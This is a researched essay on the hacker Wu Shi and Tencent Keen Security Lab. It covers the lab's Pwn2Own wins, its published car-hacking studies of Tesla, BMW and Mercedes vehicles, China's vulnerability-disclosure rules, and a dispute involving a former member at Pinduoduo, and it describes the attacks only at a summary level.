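The January date comes from Tencent Keen Security Lab itself. TMTPost's *A Glimpse Of The Life Of Chinese Hackers* (August 2016) says "Wu Shi's team" joined Tencent in early 2015. That looks a year too early, because in March 2015 he was still competing for Keen Team, with a partner from Tencent. TMTPost also mentions that Tencent had invested in the team, and may have confused the investment with the move.

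Keen Team and the Tencent PC Manager group probably cooperated without merging. Benincasa describes the laboratory as a merger of the two, but the laboratory names only Keen Team as its origin, and TMTPost still treated them as separate groups with separate leaders in August 2016.

### From selling research to drawing a salary

Before the move, Keen Team earned around ten million yuan a year (about $1.5 million) by selling flaws to software makers and other buyers, according to TMTPost. A team funded this way needs a steady supply of flaws it can sell. A corporate laboratory can spend a year looking for flaws in a car without having a customer, because its parent company pays the salaries.

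The laboratory's stated purpose is to research the security of computers, phones, applications, cloud computing and smart devices, and to use the results in Tencent's own products. It linked its work on connected cars to a company strategy called "Connect Everything". Benincasa counts the laboratory as one of seven to ten in Tencent's security research division.

Zheng Wenbin, who led a rival team at the security company Qihoo 360, told TMTPost that most pure security research was hard to turn into a business, which was why only giant companies could keep their own hackers. Those companies were also bidding against each other for talent. TMTPost put the average pay of vulnerability specialists in the millions of yuan from 2014.

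The daily work changed little under Tencent. Chen spent a small part of his time on contests and most of it looking for flaws and reporting them to vendors. TMTPost puts the rate at ten or twenty a month, apparently for his group and Tencent PC Manager combined.

### Pwn2Own 2016

Two months after the laboratory opened, Tencent entered three teams at Pwn2Own. Team Shield, from Keen Security Lab, took full control of a Mac through Safari and won $40,000. Team Sniper won $142,500, including $50,000 for an attack on Flash in Windows, and took the title "Master of Pwn" for the best overall result. A third team, from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, tried to attack Flash but failed.

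Benincasa attributes Team Sniper to Keen Security Lab alone. The lab says it won the title jointly with Tencent PC Manager, and it had no reason to share the credit if it had won alone. The two successful teams won a combined $182,500, which TMTPost rounded up to $200,000.

Chen told TMTPost that the Safari attack nearly failed because, shortly before the contest, Apple fixed two of the flaws his team had planned to use. The team went back through everything it had collected, and one member moved his bed into the office. On the third day they found a new error in Apple's graphics software, and Chen was still writing code on the flight to Vancouver.

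The accounts of this contest do not mention Wu Shi. One winner they do name is Qidan He, a 22-year-old member of the laboratory.

### What Wu Shi did there

TMTPost gives the clearest dated evidence that Wu Shi worked at the laboratory. Chen cited him as an example of the patience the job requires: "Like Wu Shi in our team." Chen said that Wu Shi had made only a few business trips in more than ten years and that coding had become his life. This description suggests that he was a senior researcher, though the article gives no title for him.

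It names Chen as the laboratory's leader. But in September 2016 The Register's *Hackers hijack Tesla Model S from afar, while the cars are moving* named Samuel Lv as the director, as did Autocar Pro's *China’s Tencent bags BMW Group’s digitalisation and IT research award* in 2018. In November 2020 Caixin's *Smart Cars and Internet of Things Face Growing Cybersecurity Risks* named Lü Yiping as director. Samuel Lv and Lü Yiping are evidently the same man, Lv Yiping of Keen Cloud Tech, and Chen more likely led the contest team.

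This makes it hard to confirm the occasional claim that Wu Shi headed the laboratory. He may have directed the research while Lv ran the organisation and dealt with car makers, but none of these sources describes this arrangement. The laboratory's introduction mentions "Wushi" only for his Pwnie nomination and doesn't name a head.

Benincasa's later article for RUSI, *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem*, includes the leader of Keen Security Lab among 40 influential people who came out of China's patriotic hacking groups of the 1990s and 2000s, but doesn't name the leader. TMTPost's account of Wu Shi's early career does not connect him with those groups, so the article is not evidence that he belonged to one.

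TMTPost is also unreliable about other parts of his life. It says his Fudan degree was in mathematics, a detail missing from the Forbes profile, and credits him with about 200 reported flaws. But it says ZDI paid him two or three thousand dollars a flaw for about ten flaws a year, or $20,000 to $30,000 a year, which is much less than the Forbes figures suggest. TMTPost also places Apple's June 2010 advisory three years after the founding of Keen Team, which began in 2011. These problems are a reason for caution about its statements on who led what.

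The article reports that during this period he thought it more legitimate to sell a flaw to the software's maker than to a security company, although security companies had been his main customers in 2010. He also thought Chinese companies were less active than foreign ones in fixing flaws.

Other people, mainly Lv and the lead vehicle researcher, Sen Nie, spoke for the laboratory on cars and AI. Nie, Liu and Du wrote *Free-Fall*, the technical paper on its best-known car attack, and Wu Shi is not listed as an author. He may have advised on or supervised this research, but nothing in the published record credits him with any part of it.

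### Taking over a Tesla, 2016

In September 2016, after several months of work, the laboratory announced that it had remotely taken control of a Tesla Model S, both parked and in motion. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) stresses that the car was unmodified and had the latest software.

The Register reported that the team could apply the brakes, unlock the doors and fold the mirrors from up to 20 kilometres (12 miles) away. The team had tested two versions of the Model S and expected the attack to work on other models. Autoblog (2016) reported that the team could also move the seats, turn on the wipers and make the touch screen unusable.

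As at Pwn2Own, the attack needed a chain of flaws. Nie and his co-authors explain that they got in over a wireless connection and then took over several of the car's computers in turn, including the gateway to the CAN bus, the internal network on which a car's components exchange commands. An attacker who can send commands on that network may be able to work the brakes, which is much more serious than hijacking only the entertainment screen.

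Tesla confirmed the flaws and fixed them in ten days. It announced the patch a day after the laboratory went public, according to a Reuters story in Fortune, *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016). *Tesla fixes security in Model S after Chinese hack* (2016) quotes the company as saying that it had already sent the update over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

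Tesla disputed that the team could work the brakes from 12 miles away. The disagreement may stem from the type of connection. The researchers' paper lists both Wi-Fi, which reaches a short distance, and the mobile phone network, which has no such limit.

### Autopilot, 2019

The laboratory next studied Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It first broke into the system remotely and presented the attack at the Black Hat conference in 2018. Tesla fixed the flaws as soon as it learned of them, according to Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

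The tests published in March 2019 used a Model S with software from the previous year. Tencent Keen Security Lab reported three results:

- An image designed to fool the car's image recognition made the wipers start.
- Misleading marks on the road made the car misjudge its lane and drive into the oncoming one.
- After breaking into Autopilot, the team steered the car with a video-game controller, even though the driver had not switched Autopilot on.

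The lane result is harder to dismiss than the steering result, which sounds the most alarming but depended on flaws that were already known. The lane attack only required changing what the car's cameras saw, not breaking into the car, so an ordinary security patch would not necessarily prevent it. But somebody has to mark the road, and an attentive driver could presumably steer back.

Lv was still citing the lane test in November 2020. He told Caixin that taking over Autopilot was "a much more serious problem than controlling the car through a network", because Tesla had handed so much of the decision-making to the system. Caixin presented the test as the laboratory's claim and did not include a reply from Tesla.

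### From BMW to Mercedes-Benz

Car makers came to treat the laboratory as a partner. It tested BMW models from January 2017 to February 2018 and then gave the company its findings. BMW responded with an award, the first of its kind, and Urban's *First-ever BMW Group Digitalization and IT Research Award goes to Tencent* announced plans for joint research. In 2020 the laboratory showed that it could take over the entertainment system of a 2017 Lexus through Bluetooth and make the car perform physical actions. It withheld the technical details because Lexus's maker, Toyota, was still working on a fix.

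The Mercedes-Benz study of May 2021 covered MBUX, the carmaker's infotainment system, and the unit that connects the car to the mobile network. Tencent Keen Security Lab worked on it from March to November 2020 in an experimental setting. The researchers first broke into the main unit with physical access and later did so remotely. They could then change the colour of the interior lights and display pictures on the screen.

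They also took over a chip in the connection unit and used it to send commands to the car's internal network, but the unit was a debug version, not one from a customer's car. Unlike the Tesla announcement, the summary of the Mercedes work doesn't mention controlling the brakes of a moving car.

The laboratory's timeline shows that it started this project on its own and first wrote to Daimler, Mercedes-Benz's parent company, on December 21, 2020, after the tests were over. Benincasa, however, calls the project an eight-month code audit "with" Mercedes-Benz. Daimler confirmed all the flaws on January 15, when some fixes were already being sent to cars, and began sending out the rest on January 30. It later gave the researchers a signed letter of thanks.

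### The rules of 2018 and 2021

While the laboratory was building these relationships abroad, the Chinese government was changing the rules on how researchers could share their findings. Chinese teams won 79 per cent of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2017. That September Zhou Hongyi, the chief executive of Qihoo 360, criticised Chinese hackers for competing overseas and argued that their knowledge should stay in China because flaws had strategic value. In 2018 the government barred researchers from overseas contests. The Tianfu Cup, a domestic contest, opened in Chengdu that November.

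This ended the series of wins that had built Keen Security Lab's reputation. The lab had won $215,000 at the 2016 phone contest alone, for attacks on an iPhone and a Google phone. Benincasa points out that nobody tried to break into an Apple or Google phone at Pwn2Own in 2022 or 2023, and suggests that the absence of Chinese teams, including Keen's, could be the reason.

The second change came in September 2021 with a new regulation. According to Benincasa's *From World Champions to State Assets* in War on the Rocks, it requires researchers to hand any zero-day to state authorities within 48 hours. Two months later, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a flaw in software used all over the internet, and reported it to the software's maker. The authorities penalised Alibaba for not also reporting it to them.

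In 2010 Wu Shi said he would sell vulnerabilities only to buyers who reported them to the software's maker. Under a 48-hour rule, the maker may still get its report, but the state gets one too, probably long before a fix is ready.

Benincasa argues that what elite Chinese researchers find is "likely shared with government agencies". He bases this on the 48-hour rule and on a national flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Companies join the database voluntarily, and Tencent is in the top tier, whose members must submit the most flaws each year. In 2017, the American firm Recorded Future found that the ministry assesses whether submitted flaws could be useful in intelligence work.

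This inference about Tencent is reasonable but unproven. Benincasa relies on the regulation and company ties, and he doesn't trace any flaw from Keen Security Lab to a spying operation. His closest example involves Qihoo 360, where a group working for the ministry exploited a flaw that Qihoo had discovered, a month before the flaw became public. He says only that this case raises questions.

The argument is weaker still for the work described above, because the Pwn2Own wins and the car studies all came before September 2021. Benincasa also says Tencent's relationship with the government has been more strained in recent years than its rivals' relationships have. None of his evidence concerns anything Wu Shi did.

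Tencent, the laboratory's parent, may have become less open with foreign companies. Until at least 2020 it reported more zero-days to American bounty programmes than any other Chinese company except Qihoo 360. After that it cut back its reports to Google and Microsoft, though Benincasa does not establish why.

### The dismissal of Qidan He

Qidan He, known online as Flanker, left Keen Security Lab and later ran security at Pinduoduo, one of China's largest online retailers. In January 2021 he wrote on Weibo that he had left Pinduoduo because it planned to involve him in illegal acts against his will. Benincasa says Pinduoduo dismissed him for refusing to carry out hacking attacks.

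Well-known hackers defended Flanker, including a person Benincasa calls "the founder" of Keen Security Lab. This person wrote that Flanker often came to talk in the evenings while he worked at Pinduoduo, and said that managers were pressing him to do illegal things and had made his work difficult when he refused.

Benincasa does not name the founder in either account, and there is not enough evidence here to attribute the statement to Wu Shi. He is an obvious candidate because TMTPost credits his team with founding the laboratory, but Lv and Chen could also be described as founders.

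Whoever made it was repeating what Flanker had said, so it is good evidence that Flanker complained at the time but weaker evidence of what Pinduoduo did. Some support came in April 2023 from reports that Pinduoduo had formed a team of about 100 engineers and product managers to find flaws in Android phones and use them to spy on customers and competitors. Pinduoduo later disbanded the team, and regulators took no action.

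Benincasa's report says Flanker had been at Pinduoduo for more than four years, but the founder's statement says just over one. The shorter period fits better with Flanker's contest wins for Keen Security Lab in 2016. His website, flankerhqd, lists the Pinduoduo job without mentioning how it ended. He now works for another online retailer, JD.com.

### Wu Shi after 2016

TMTPost reported in August 2016 that Wu Shi was at the laboratory. No later dated source has been found that places him there or announces his departure, a new job or a successor, although Chinese-language coverage may well contain one. Lv's appearances as director do not show that he later replaced Wu Shi, because Lv already held that post in September 2016.

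The laboratory was still active in December 2025, when its Chinese blog published an analysis of a newly found flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Other recent posts cover using large language models to compare programs and preparing data to train such models for security work. The laboratory does not name its current head on the blog.
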